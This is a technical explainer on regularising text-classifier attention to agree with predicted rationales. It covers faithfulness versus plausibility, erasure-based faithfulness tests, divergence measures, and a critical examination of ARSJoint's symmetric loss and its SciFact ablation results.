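# Regularising attention to agree with a model's predicted rationales: symmetric divergence losses and their effect on explanations

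## Attention, rationales and how explanations are judged

Some text classifiers provide two ways to see which parts of a text mattered to a decision. One is a rationale, the words or sentences that the model marks as evidence for its label. The other is the model's attention weights, internal numbers that set how much each word or sentence contributes to an average. When the two point to different parts of the text, a term in the training objective called a coupling loss penalises the disagreement. The clearest example is in ARSJoint, a 2021 system that checks scientific claims against research abstracts. Judging what such a loss achieves requires understanding how rationales and attention weights are produced and what would make either a good explanation.

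### Two accounts of one decision

Suppose a classifier has to decide whether a four-sentence abstract supports the claim that vitamin D prevents flu. Sentence 1 gives background, sentence 2 describes a randomised trial, sentence 3 reports fewer infections among people who took the vitamin, and sentence 4 concludes that supplements help. An encoder, the part of the network that reads the text, turns each sentence i into a vector hᵢ. A small scoring function gives each vector a number eᵢ, and the softmax function converts these scores into weights:

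αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σₖ exp(eₖ)

Scores of 0, 1, 3 and 2 give weights of 0.03, 0.09, 0.64 and 0.24. The weights are never negative and sum to 1, so they form an attention distribution. The classifier then computes the weighted average h = Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ and predicts the label from h.

The weight of 0.64 applies to the vector for sentence 3, which may also hold information from other sentences, so 0.64 may not be sentence 3's share of the decision. Jain and Wallace (2019) point out in *Attention is not Explanation* that a recurrent encoder, which reads a text word by word and carries information along, lets every word influence the vector at every position. A heat map that displays the weights over the original words doesn't show this mixing.

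A rationale predictor estimates the probability that each sentence belongs to the rationale, usually by passing a score sᵢ through the sigmoid function, pᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−sᵢ)). For the vitamin abstract, it might output 0.05, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.80. These sum to 2.05 because each probability is computed separately and, unlike attention weights, they do not have to sum to 1. Two sentences that both state the finding can each receive a probability near 1, whereas attention that treats them equally can give each at most 0.5.

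Such predictors are usually trained on human rationales. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) collects seven datasets in which annotators marked the supporting snippets. In one of its baseline systems, a first model classifies each sentence as rationale or not, and a second model predicts the label from the selected sentences alone. The second model's prediction can therefore depend only on text in the rationale, whereas a model that reads the whole text and marks a rationale separately may also use text outside it.

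### Faithfulness, plausibility and consistency

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties that earlier researchers had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and researchers commonly measure it as overlap with a human rationale. Consistency, a third property, is the agreement between two explanations from the same model.

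An explanation can score perfectly on plausibility and consistency and still be unfaithful. Suppose almost every training abstract containing the word "randomised" supported its claim, and the vitamin classifier learnt to predict "supports" whenever the word occurs. Its attention might still favour sentences 3 and 4, the same two that its rationale predictor picks and human annotators mark. But the label would depend on information about "randomised" that the encoder carried from sentence 2 into the later vectors. If someone rewrote sentences 3 and 4 to report more infections, the label would stay at "supports", so both the attention and the predicted rationale would misdescribe the model.

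Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to measure faithfulness, because people who could already tell how the model reasons would not need the explanation. A useful explanation may also be unfaithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would do better with this display because they could see when to trust the answer, although the highlights are unrelated to how the system made its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any explanation method to be faithful everywhere, and argue for judging how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks or regions of input.

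In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) report the conclusion of Neely and colleagues that agreement between explanation methods should not be used as a criterion of quality without a proper ground truth. This matters for coupling losses because they optimise agreement directly.

### Testing by erasure

If a rationale really carried the decision, removing it should hurt the prediction, and keeping only the rationale should preserve it. DeYoung and colleagues turn this into two scores. Write m(x)ⱼ for the probability that model m gives to its predicted class j on the full input x, r for the rationale, and x∖r for the input without it:

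comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x∖r)ⱼ

sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ

A good rationale has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The class j stays fixed throughout, which *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) makes explicit for comprehensiveness. Suppose the vitamin classifier gives "supports" a probability of 0.92 on the full abstract, 0.90 without sentences 3 and 4, and 0.55 on those two sentences alone. Comprehensiveness is then 0.02 and sufficiency 0.37. Both scores are poor, a failure that agreement with annotators would not have shown.

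DeYoung and colleagues evaluate explanations that score every word, instead of selecting some, by taking the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words and averaging the results. They used this procedure to compare attention with two attribution methods applied to the same models: gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each word, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour on altered copies of the input. Attention had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three on all seven datasets, but ranked human-marked words best on five. On film reviews, attention scored 0.417 for agreement with people, against 0.385 for gradients and 0.280 for LIME. Its comprehensiveness was 0.129, against 0.142 for gradients and 0.187 for LIME. The sufficiency results were more mixed, with attention ahead of gradients on five datasets. The comparison shows that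 one explanation can be more plausible than another but less faithful, though it is not evidence about coupling losses because these models had no rationale predictor.

A known weakness of erasure is that it produces text unlike the model's training data. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, note that the remaining text is often incomplete and ungrammatical. In one of their examples, a sentiment model was more confident that a review was positive when given only "the greatest family-oriented" than when given the full sentence, which makes sufficiency negative. They interpret sufficiency as a measure of how much the surrounding context affects the prediction. On the same human rationales, sufficiency was positive overall for BERT, a widely used pretrained encoder, and negative overall for the newer ModernBERT.

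Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, explain why unnatural inputs distort the scores. For example, a model may learn the sentiment of single words without being trained on the special mask symbol that replaces an erased word. Its output for that symbol then depends largely on its starting weights and training settings, and so does every erasure score computed from that output. Their remedy is to add randomly erased copies of the inputs, with the original labels, to each training batch. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average across six datasets. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) describes a milder option, which leaves each word in place but blanks out part of its vector according to its importance score.

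The weakness matters most when researchers compare two models. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) presents evidence that each model responds to repeated masking in its own way, which undermines the inference that a model with a better average score is more interpretable. Researchers normally test a coupling loss by comparing a model trained with it to one trained without it, so a small difference in erasure scores deserves some suspicion.

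### Measuring disagreement between distributions

A coupling loss needs a number for how far apart two accounts are. Most of the candidates come from information theory. For two distributions p and q over the same sentences, and with natural logarithms, the definitions in Nielsen (2019), in *On a generalization of the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the JS-symmetrization of distances*, reduce to one line each:

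| Quantity | Formula |
|---|---|
| Entropy | H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ |
| Cross-entropy | H(p, q) = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln qᵢ |
| Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence | KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) = H(p, q) − H(p) |
| Jeffreys divergence | J(p, q) = KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p) |
| Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence | JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), where m = (p + q)/2 |

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when one sentence has all the weight and largest when the weights are equal. Cross-entropy is the average log loss when a distribution q is used to predict outcomes drawn from a distribution p. Subtracting the entropy of p gives the KL divergence, which is zero only when p and q are identical.

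KL depends on the order of its arguments. With p = (0.5, 0.5) and q = (0.9, 0.1), KL(p‖q) is 0.51 and KL(q‖p) is 0.37. Jeffreys and JS are both symmetric, and here they equal 0.88 and 0.10. Jeffreys has no upper limit, and grows very large when one distribution assigns almost no probability to a sentence that the other favours. JS never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69. Jeffreys is defined here as the sum of the two KL terms. *Tight Bounds for Symmetric Divergence Measures* (2014) defines it as half that sum, but a loss can absorb the factor of two into its weighting.

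A rationale predictor's outputs do not sum to 1 across sentences, so they must be converted before any of these formulas apply. One can divide each output by their total, or treat each sentence as its own two-way distribution, (pᵢ, 1 − pᵢ). Kamp and colleagues use the second approach for human rationales, with a binary cross-entropy between each token's 0-or-1 label and its attention weight.

### The dispute of 2019

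Researchers had already questioned whether attention explains a model's predictions before ARSJoint appeared. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention is faithful, its weights should correlate with other measures of importance, and different weights should produce different predictions. They tested both claims on text classification, question answering and inference between sentences, mostly with a BiLSTM, a recurrent encoder that reads the text in both directions.

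Neither expectation held up well. Jain and Wallace compared the attention ranking of words with the gradient ranking using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The averages for the BiLSTM ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. For a simple encoder that processes each word separately, they ranged from 0.48 to 0.84, which fits the suspicion that the low agreement comes from the encoder mixing information between words. Next they shuffled the attention weights of trained models, and searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the output nearly unchanged. Such weights were often easy to find. In one negative film review, attention could move from "waste" to "was" and the predicted score stayed at 0.01. The notable exceptions included patients whom a model had classed as diabetic from their hospital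 notes, where a few telling words seem to have determined the prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but disputed the second experiment. They argued that a model learns its attention parameters together with the rest of its parameters, so swapping in arbitrary weights one text at a time does not give a rival explanation that any real model would produce. They added that attention offers *an* explanation, which the existence of another does not refute. They also found that some of the datasets were poor test cases. Giving every word in the AG News articles equal weight lowered the F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, only from 0.964 to 0.960.

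Their stronger experiment trained a whole adversarial model to imitate the original's predictions with different attention. Its loss was the distance between the two models' predictions minus λ·KL(αₐ‖α_b), where αₐ and α_b are the adversary's and the original's attention and λ weights the divergence term. On IMDb film reviews, an adversary reached an average JS divergence of 0.405 from the original attention with an F1 of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original. Attention could therefore differ substantially without lowering F1, though less freely than Jain and Wallace had suggested from their search.

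Wiegreffe and Pinter showed, however, that the learnt weights were not arbitrary by using them in a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. On IMDb this network scored 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.888 with weights it learnt itself and 0.700 with an adversary's. The adversary's weights also did badly on two of the other three datasets, but on the anemia records they worked as well as the originals.

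The adversarial loss is roughly a coupling loss with its sign reversed, since it rewards distance from a reference pattern rather than closeness to it. If training can push attention away from a reference while barely changing the predictions, it can presumably also pull attention towards a predicted rationale without changing the basis of the decision. This is an inference, since neither 2019 paper trained attention on predicted rationales.

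Other work has largely left the dispute unresolved. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, found that attention is a noisy predictor of importance, and that ranking attention weights by their gradients often predicts their effects better than ranking them by size. Lopardo and colleagues, who derived exact expressions for a one-layer attention model, judge that the debate proved neither side right, but favour gradients and LIME over attention alone. Much of the evidence comes from small classifiers. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes this limit and studies the question in language models that generate text. People still use attention over sentences as an explanation, and sometimes test it. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) does so by deleting the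 most attended sentences of a legal case and checking how the prediction changes.

Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. The same distinction applies to coupling losses. Penalising disagreement raises consistency almost by definition, and may also raise plausibility if the rationale predictor has learnt from human rationales. Neither implies faithfulness, as the vitamin classifier showed, so whether forcing two accounts to agree makes either more faithful is a separate question.

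## ARSJoint: tying retrieval attention to evidence selection in scientific claim checking

ARSJoint finds research abstracts relevant to a scientific claim, picks out the sentences that bear on it, and predicts whether they support or refute it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Abstract, Rationale, Stance*, trained a single model for all three tasks and added a loss that couples its retrieval attention with its predicted rationale. They directly measured the effect of this coupling on SciFact, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of human annotators.

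### The SciFact benchmark

Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fact or Fiction*, built SciFact from 1,409 claims and a corpus of 5,183 abstracts, largely biomedical. Annotators took sentences in which one paper cites another and rewrote them as claims about a single finding. A cited paper normally supports the sentence that cites it, so an expert also negated some claims to obtain refuted ones. For each claim, annotators who had not written it labelled each cited abstract as "supports", "refutes" or "no info". They found evidence in 63 per cent of the cited abstracts. The corpus also contains distractor abstracts, which often discuss similar topics.

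Annotators who chose "supports" or "refutes" also had to mark at least one rationale, a minimal set of sentences that would justify the label to an expert when read in the context of the abstract. There are 1,542 single-sentence rationales and 103 longer ones, and an abstract can contain up to three separate rationales for the same claim. A second annotator independently labelled 232 claim-abstract pairs. Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.75 for the labels and 0.71 for the rationale sentences.

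Wadden and colleagues hoped that rationales would help researchers build models that can identify the sentences necessary for their own decisions. The annotations alone cannot show whether a model does this, because they record only which sentences are enough for an expert to reach a decision.

SciFact has four scores, each reported as precision, recall and F1:

| Score | What counts as correct |
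|---|---|
| Selection-Only | A predicted sentence that belongs to a human rationale, provided that the model also picked the rest of that rationale and did not answer "no info" |
| Selection+Label | The same, and the predicted label is right |
| Label-Only | An abstract that does contain evidence, with the right label |
| Label+Rationale | The same, and the predicted sentences include a complete human rationale |

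Suppose annotators marked sentences 3 and 4 of the four-sentence abstract about vitamin D and flu as two separate rationales. A model that predicts "supports" and picks sentences 2 and 3 gets full abstract-level credit, because sentence 3 is a complete rationale. Its sentence-level precision and recall are both one half, because sentence 2 is wrong and sentence 4 is missing. If the annotators had marked sentences 3 and 4 as one joint rationale, picking only sentence 3 would have earned just the Label-Only credit.

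### Three modules on one encoder

The original SciFact baseline was a pipeline of separate components for retrieval, rationale selection and labelling, so errors in one could carry over to the next. Li, Burns and Peng (2020), in *A Paragraph-level Multi-task Learning Model for Scientific Fact-Verification*, merged the last two. Their model, Paragraph-Joint, feeds the claim and the whole abstract to one encoder and trains rationale selection and labelling together. On the 300 development claims it reached a Selection+Label F1 of 55.2, against 52.1 for their own pipeline version. When Li and colleagues supplied the correct abstracts instead of retrieving them, the joint model had no advantage, scoring 61.3 against the pipeline's 62.3. Joint training therefore seems to help the model handle irrelevant abstracts, which makes retrieval an obvious candidate for joint training too.

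ARSJoint ties retrieval attention to evidence selection. Running a large encoder over every abstract in the corpus would be slow, so it first uses a fast similarity comparison to narrow the corpus to 30 candidates per claim, or 12 during training. The encoder then reads the claim, the title and all the sentences of a candidate abstract as one sequence. Zhang and colleagues tried two encoders, RoBERTa, trained on general text, and BioBERT, trained on biomedical text. All three of ARSJoint's modules use the encoder's output.

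The retrieval module predicts whether the abstract is relevant to the claim. It uses hierarchical attention: one layer combines word vectors into sentence vectors, and another combines sentence vectors into a document vector. The sentence-level layer transforms each sentence vector Hᵢ into uᵢ = tanh(W₁Hᵢ + b₁), where W₁ and b₁ are learnt. A second learnt layer scores each uᵢ, and softmax turns the scores into the attention weights αᵢ used to average the uᵢ. The title counts as an extra sentence because it may help to show what the abstract is about. The module multiplies the document vector element by element with a claim vector, and a small network turns the result into a probability of relevance. The coupling loss regularises the sentence weights αᵢ.

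The rationale module takes the abstract's sentences as input, without the title. It uses word-level attention to build a vector for each sentence, then estimates the probability that the sentence is evidence, with a separate two-way softmax for each one.

The stance module predicts "supports", "refutes" or "no info" using only the selected sentences, which are those with an estimated probability of being evidence above one half. It uses its own sentence-level attention layer to combine their vectors, then compares the result with the claim vector. If the model selects sentences 3 and 4 of the vitamin abstract, the vector for sentence 2 is not used directly in the verdict, though information from sentence 2 can still reach the verdict through the encoder.

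Early in training the rationale module makes many mistakes, and a stance module that received only its choices would learn from poor material. ARSJoint therefore uses scheduled sampling, which it takes from Paragraph-Joint. Training starts with the sentences that humans marked and gradually replaces them with the model's own choices. In epoch e of E, the probability of using the model's choices is

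p = sin(π/2 × (e − 1)/(E − 1))

This is 0 in the first epoch, 0.5 a third of the way through, 0.71 at the halfway point and 1 in the last epoch. By the end, the stance module receives the same kind of input as it will on new claims.

### The rationale regularisation term

Each module has a cross-entropy loss that compares its output with the human label. The total loss adds the coupling loss, which Zhang and colleagues call rationale regularisation (RR):

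L = λ₁L_ret + λ₂L_rat + λ₃L_sta + γL_RR

The λs and γ are weights that set how much each part matters. The new term is

D(p‖q) = −Σᵢ (pᵢ log qᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) log(1 − qᵢ))

L_RR = D(α‖yʳ) + D(yʳ‖α)

where the sum runs over the sentences of the abstract, α is the retrieval attention and yʳ is the output of the rationale module. Swapping α and yʳ leaves L_RR unchanged, so it is symmetric. The paper describes it as based on a symmetric divergence, but D as printed is a binary cross-entropy for each sentence, which is generally above zero even when the two accounts agree exactly.

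Two details of the loss are unclear. The text around the formula describes yʳ as the estimated output of rationale selection, but elsewhere in the paper yʳ stands for the human evidence labels, which are 0 or 1. Here it probably means the predicted probabilities, since a 0 or 1 inside the logarithm would make the loss infinite for most attention weights. The retrieval attention also covers the title, but the sum includes only the abstract's sentences. Zhang and colleagues do not explain whether they drop the title's weight or rescale the others.

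They add the term because they "assume that the abstract retrieval module should have good interpretability", and so should give high attention to the evidence sentences that influence the retrieval result. Rationale selection looks for the same sentences, so they expect linking the two modules to help both.

This approach has some merit because SciFact's distractors often share a topic with the relevant abstracts, so a retrieval module that relied only on topic words would accept many of them. The sentences that report the finding better indicate whether an abstract addresses the claim.

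But a sentence outside the rationale can show that an abstract is relevant. In the vitamin abstract, the mention of vitamin D and flu in sentence 1, a background sentence, might be enough. Faithful attention would then favour sentence 1, and the regularisation term would penalise this. Training could make retrieval rely on sentences 3 and 4 instead, as intended. It could also shift the attention weights to those sentences while the encoder carried the topic information from sentence 1 into their vectors. Both outcomes would lower the loss, so telling them apart would require an additional test.

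### The ablation on the development claims

Zhang and colleagues trained the model with and without the term, once for each encoder, and scored it on the 300 development claims because the test labels are not public. Each cell below gives precision / recall / F1.

| Score | BioBERT, no term | BioBERT, with term | RoBERTa, no term | RoBERTa, with term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection-Only | 75.4 / 57.7 / 65.3 | 76.2 / 58.5 / 66.2 | 70.9 / 56.6 / 62.9 | 67.9 / 57.1 / 62.0 |
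| Selection+Label | 63.6 / 48.6 / 55.1 | 66.5 / 51.1 / 57.8 | 56.8 / 45.4 / 50.5 | 55.5 / 46.7 / 50.7 |
| Label-Only | 72.7 / 57.4 / 64.2 | 75.3 / 59.8 / 66.7 | 66.1 / 56.0 / 60.6 | 64.5 / 57.4 / 60.8 |
| Label+Rationale | 67.9 / 53.6 / 59.9 | 70.5 / 56.0 / 62.4 | 61.0 / 51.7 / 56.0 | 59.1 / 52.6 / 55.7 |

With BioBERT, every number improves, and F1 rises by 2.7 points on Selection+Label and 2.5 on Label+Rationale. With RoBERTa, the term raises recall and lowers precision on all four scores, so F1 changes little. It rises by 0.2 on Selection+Label and Label-Only, and falls by 0.3 on Label+Rationale and 0.9 on Selection-Only.

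The BioBERT gain matters to the paper's main claim. Without the regularisation term, ARSJoint scores about the same as Paragraph-Joint (55.1 against 55.2 on Selection+Label, and 59.9 for both on Label+Rationale). It also trails VerT5erini, a pipeline of much larger models, whose best results on the two scores are 57.1 and 62.4. With the term, ARSJoint leads on Selection+Label with 57.8 and ties VerT5erini on Label+Rationale. But the choice of encoder made a bigger difference. Without regularisation, replacing RoBERTa with BioBERT adds 4.6 points on Selection+Label and 3.9 on Label+Rationale.

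Zhang and colleagues call the BioBERT difference "significant" but report no significance test. They also give one score per configuration, with no repeated runs from different random seeds, so the run-to-run variation is unknown. This is a serious gap for a large encoder trained on 809 claims.

The improvement comes from only a few abstracts. The development set has 209 abstracts that support or refute a claim, so the rise in Label+Rationale recall from 53.6 to 56.0 corresponds to 117 correct abstracts instead of 112. Label-Only recall also rises, from 120 abstracts to 125. Even in the most favourable case, where the regularised model kept every abstract that the other model had right and added five, a two-sided sign test gives p = 0.06, meaning that chance alone would produce a split at least this lopsided about 6% of the time. If the regularised model lost some abstracts and gained others,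 the p-value would be higher. The Selection+Label gain isn't separate confirmation, because a sentence scores only if its abstract has the right label, so one corrected label can add several correct sentences.

Something besides the term also changed. For each version of the model, Zhang and colleagues ran a separate automatic search for the loss weights, with 100 trials and a permitted range from 0.1 to 12. The BioBERT searches ended with these values:

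| Loss weight | No term | With term |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval (λ₁) | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Rationale selection (λ₂) | 10.8 | 12.0 |
| Stance (λ₃) | 4.7 | 1.1 |
| Regularisation (γ) | – | 1.9 |

The stance loss had 44 per cent of the weight of the rationale loss in the model without the term and 9 per cent in the model with it. A change of that size could affect the scores by itself. In the RoBERTa models, the retrieval weight was 2.7 without the term and 0.9 with it. Two of the BioBERT values lie at the edge of the permitted range, so better settings may exist outside it.

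Tuning each system separately is a fair way to compare the finished systems, since each gets the settings that suit it, but it does not isolate the effect of the regularisation term. To measure that, one would also want to retrain the regularised model with γ set to zero and everything else unchanged, over several seeds.

The term acts on retrieval attention and rationale selection, yet Selection-Only F1, the score closest to rationale selection, rose by only 0.9 with BioBERT. Most of the improvement came from the labels. Among the sentences that count as correctly selected, the share whose abstract also had the right label rose from 84 to 87 per cent. The term may have improved the labels indirectly, through the encoder that all three modules share, but the lower stance weight may also have reduced overfitting in the stance module. The reported results fit both explanations.

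### What is known about the attention itself

The four SciFact scores measure how well the model's labels and selected sentences match those of annotators, so an improvement in them is evidence of better task performance and more plausible rationales. None of the scores uses the attention weights, so the ablation table could look the same whether the retrieval attention became more faithful, became less faithful or did not change.

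Even as a measure of plausibility, the sentence scores are imprecise. In *MULTIVERS*, Wadden, Lo and colleagues (2021) had two annotators independently judge 151 pairs of claims and abstracts from SciFact, then scored the second annotator against the first as they would a model. The second annotator reached an F1 of 89.1 on labels but only 67.4 on labelled rationale sentences. Three automatic systems given the same abstracts scored between 64.1 and 75.0 on the sentences. Experts largely agree on whether an abstract supports a claim but often choose different sentences to justify it, so it is hard to conclude much from a point or two of extra agreement with one set of choices.

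Zhang and colleagues print attention values for only one example, the claim that Ly6C-high monocytes, a type of white blood cell, have a lower inflammatory capacity than Ly6C-low ones. In the abstract paired with this claim, a sentence about which cells gather during acute inflammation of the abdominal lining receives an attention weight of 0.1613. Both the annotators and the model marked it as evidence. An opening sentence about monocytes in general, which neither marked, receives 0.0745. Zhang and colleagues note that the attention is consistent with the human and predicted rationales, and conclude that the retrieval module "has good interpretability".

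In the example, the attention matches both the predicted rationale, which is consistency, and the human rationale, which is plausibility. The attention weights come from the model trained with the regularisation term, and none are given for the unregularised model on the same abstract. The table would look similar if attention had already favoured the inflammation sentence before regularisation. An average over the development set for both models would have shown at least whether the term brought attention closer to the rationales.

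Measuring faithfulness would require an erasure test, comparing how far the predicted relevance falls after deleting the most attended sentences with how far it falls after deleting random ones. Running this test on models trained with and without the regularisation term would show whether regularisation made the attended sentences matter more to retrieval. The sentences should be deleted before encoding, because removing only their vectors from the weighted average would leave behind whatever the encoder had copied from them into other sentences' vectors. Zhang and colleagues ran no erasure test of either kind.

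Even if that experiment succeeded, it would explain only part of the system. L_RR regularises the attention used to decide whether an abstract is relevant. The stance module, which produces the verdict, has its own attention over the selected sentences, and L_RR does not include those weights. For the vitamin abstract, perfectly faithful retrieval attention could show a user why ARSJoint considered the study, but not why it answered "supports" rather than "refutes". The two decisions may depend on different words, since "Vitamin D" and "flu" help to make the abstract relevant, while "fewer" determines the direction of the result.

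The predicted rationale is more closely connected to the verdict, since the stance module receives only the selected sentence vectors. But selection would not remove a shortcut like the one based on the word "randomised", because the encoder can carry it into the selected vectors.

### Later systems without the term

MultiVerS, the system that Wadden, Lo and colleagues introduced in the 2021 paper, takes a simpler approach. It encodes the claim and the full abstract with Longformer, an encoder for long texts, and predicts the label directly from a summary vector that can draw on every word. A separate output scores each sentence as evidence. The training loss has two parts and no attention term:

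L = L_label + λL_rationale

MultiVerS applies a rule after training to make its label and rationale consistent. If the label is "no info", it returns no rationale. If the label is "supports" or "refutes" and no sentence scores above 0.5, it returns the highest-scoring sentence. Every "supports" or "refutes" verdict therefore comes with evidence, but the rule doesn't change how the model reaches the verdict, so this consistency doesn't indicate whether the rationale is faithful.

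On the SciFact test claims, MultiVerS reached an F1 of 72.5 on Label-Only and 67.2 on Selection+Label. ARSJoint's Label-Only F1 on the same benchmark is 71.2. A system can evidently do as well without coupling attention to rationales. However, the comparison does not show that the coupling term is useless, because MultiVerS also had a different encoder and extra training on Wikipedia claims and on biomedical papers with automatically generated labels. Without the extra training, its Label-Only F1 fell to 63.3.

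One of the MultiVerS experiments comes close to the missing sufficiency test, though its model has no coupling loss. Wadden and colleagues trained the model to label full abstracts, then gave it only the predicted rationales at test time. Label-Only F1 on SciFact dropped from 72.5 to 60.3, so the rationales left out much of what the model relied on or presented it in an unfamiliar form.

An analysis of 128 test examples helps to separate these possibilities. An annotator sorted them by whether the human rationale made sense on its own or needed the rest of the abstract, for instance to identify which drug "it" referred to. Given the correct abstracts, the full-abstract model had an F1 of 84.5 on the self-contained examples and 72.7 on the context-dependent ones. When it was given only the predicted rationales, its F1 fell to 68.7 and 23.1. The larger drop, on the context-dependent examples,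 is largely desirable, since the model often answered that the evidence was insufficient. The smaller drop on the self-contained examples is harder to interpret. The model may have depended on sentences outside the rationale, or it may have handled the shortened input badly because it was never trained on any.

Wadden and colleagues also trained a pipeline whose labelling model always worked from rationales alone. It scored 70.0 on the context-dependent examples, where the rationale alone does not justify a label, and they conclude that it had learnt to make predictions from insufficient evidence. Restricting a model to its rationale guarantees that the label depends on those sentences, but they may still be a poor justification for it. ARSJoint falls between these designs, because its verdict uses only selected sentences but their vectors reflect the full abstract. Wadden and colleagues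 did not test ARSJoint this way, so it is not known how its verdicts would change if it had to encode the selected sentences alone.

The same group later tested SciFact systems on a more realistic corpus. In *SCIFACT-OPEN*, Wadden, Lo and colleagues (2022) took 279 of the test claims and expanded the corpus to 500,000 abstracts. There were too many claim-abstract pairs to label them all, so they pooled the 250 most confident predictions from each of four systems. Experts judged the resulting 732 distinct pairs, and every other new pair counted as containing no evidence. The scores below are Label-Only F1. The last column recomputes each system's score without the evidence that only its own predictions added to the pool.

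| System | Original corpus | 500,000 abstracts | 500,000 abstracts, own predictions left out of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerT5erini | 68.2 | 36.4 | 30.5 |
| Paragraph-Joint | 69.1 | 50.3 | 42.3 |
| MultiVerS | 72.5 | 52.4 | 51.6 |
| ARSJoint | 71.2 | 41.4 | 41.4 |

ARSJoint's fall from 71.2 to 41.4 overstates its decline, because it became available after the annotation was complete and contributed nothing to the pool, so any evidence that it alone found counted as an error. Wadden and colleagues warn that its score is not comparable with the others in the middle column, and recommend comparing the scores in the last column instead. ARSJoint scores about the same as Paragraph-Joint there, at 41.4 against 42.3, and its score had a standard deviation of 2.7 when they resampled the claims. There is thus no sign that the regularised model generalises better than its closest predecessor,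 though the two also differ in their encoders and retrieval module, not only in the regularisation term. SciFact-Open does not score rationales, so it provides no further evidence about them or about the attention.

By 2026, developers commonly gave a general-purpose language model the claim and the source text. The model either returned a verdict with a written explanation, as in *DeepSciVerify* (2026), or found the supporting passages and gave the verdict in a single call, as in *RefVerifier* (2026). *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan P, Narenkarthik K and Naren Kumar C, 2026) found that Qwen3 8B, a small open model not trained on the task, reached an average F1 of 0.79 across the three labels on a mixture of SciFact and clinical claims, compared with 0.32 for a classifier trained on general inference data.

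## What the symmetric loss rewards, worked through with numbers

ARSJoint's regularisation term rewards certainty as well as agreement between attention and rationale, because it consists of cross-entropies, and a cross-entropy includes the uncertainty of one of the distributions it compares. The calculations in this section are this reference's own analysis of the printed formula and use natural logarithms. Zhang and colleagues report no values for the term.

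### A divergence with the entropies left in

Take a single sentence with attention weight α and rationale output y. The formula treats each number as the probability of "yes" in a yes/no distribution, so it compares (α, 1 − α) with (y, 1 − y). Write h(α) = −α ln α − (1 − α) ln(1 − α) for the entropy of such a distribution, and kl(α‖y) for the KL divergence between the two. Cross-entropy is entropy plus KL divergence, which gives

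D(α‖y) = h(α) + kl(α‖y)

D(y‖α) = h(y) + kl(y‖α)

and the loss ℓ for the sentence is the sum:

ℓ = kl(α‖y) + kl(y‖α) + h(α) + h(y)

The KL terms sum to the Jeffreys divergence, which is zero whenever α = y, but the entropies are zero only when α and y are each exactly 0 or 1. Nielsen (2010), in *A family of statistical symmetric divergences based on Jensen's inequality*, rearranges the same identity to give the Jeffreys divergence as the sum of the two cross-entropies minus the two entropies. ARSJoint's formula does not subtract the entropies.

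The omission does no harm in ordinary classification, because training cannot change the label's entropy. It matters when the roles are swapped, because the reversed cross-entropy contains the entropy of the model's own prediction. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels*, extended the symmetric idea from KL divergence to cross-entropy by training image classifiers on the sum of the usual cross-entropy and its reverse. Ibraheem (2025), in *Regularizing cross entropy loss via minimum entropy and K-L divergence*, derives the entropy term and deliberately uses it to sharpen predictions when classifying handwritten letters. Sharp predictions are a reasonable goal there, because each image has one correct class. The labels are also fixed, so training can change only the prediction. In ARSJoint the model produces both sides of the comparison,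 so training can lower both entropies.

Now take a four-sentence abstract in which sentences 1 and 2 both report the finding. Attention is (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) and the rationale outputs are (0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1). Each evidence sentence costs

D(α‖y) = −0.4 ln 0.9 − 0.6 ln 0.1 = 1.424

D(y‖α) = −0.9 ln 0.4 − 0.1 ln 0.6 = 0.876

or 2.30 together. Each of the other sentences costs 2 × 0.325 = 0.65, all of it entropy, because both accounts give 0.1. The abstract's total is 5.90. The table compares this with some pairs that agree exactly.

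| Attention | Rationale outputs | KL terms | Entropies | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1) | 2.60 | 3.30 | 5.90 |
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | the same | 0 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | the same | 0 | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | the same | 0 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | the same | 0 | 0 | 0 |

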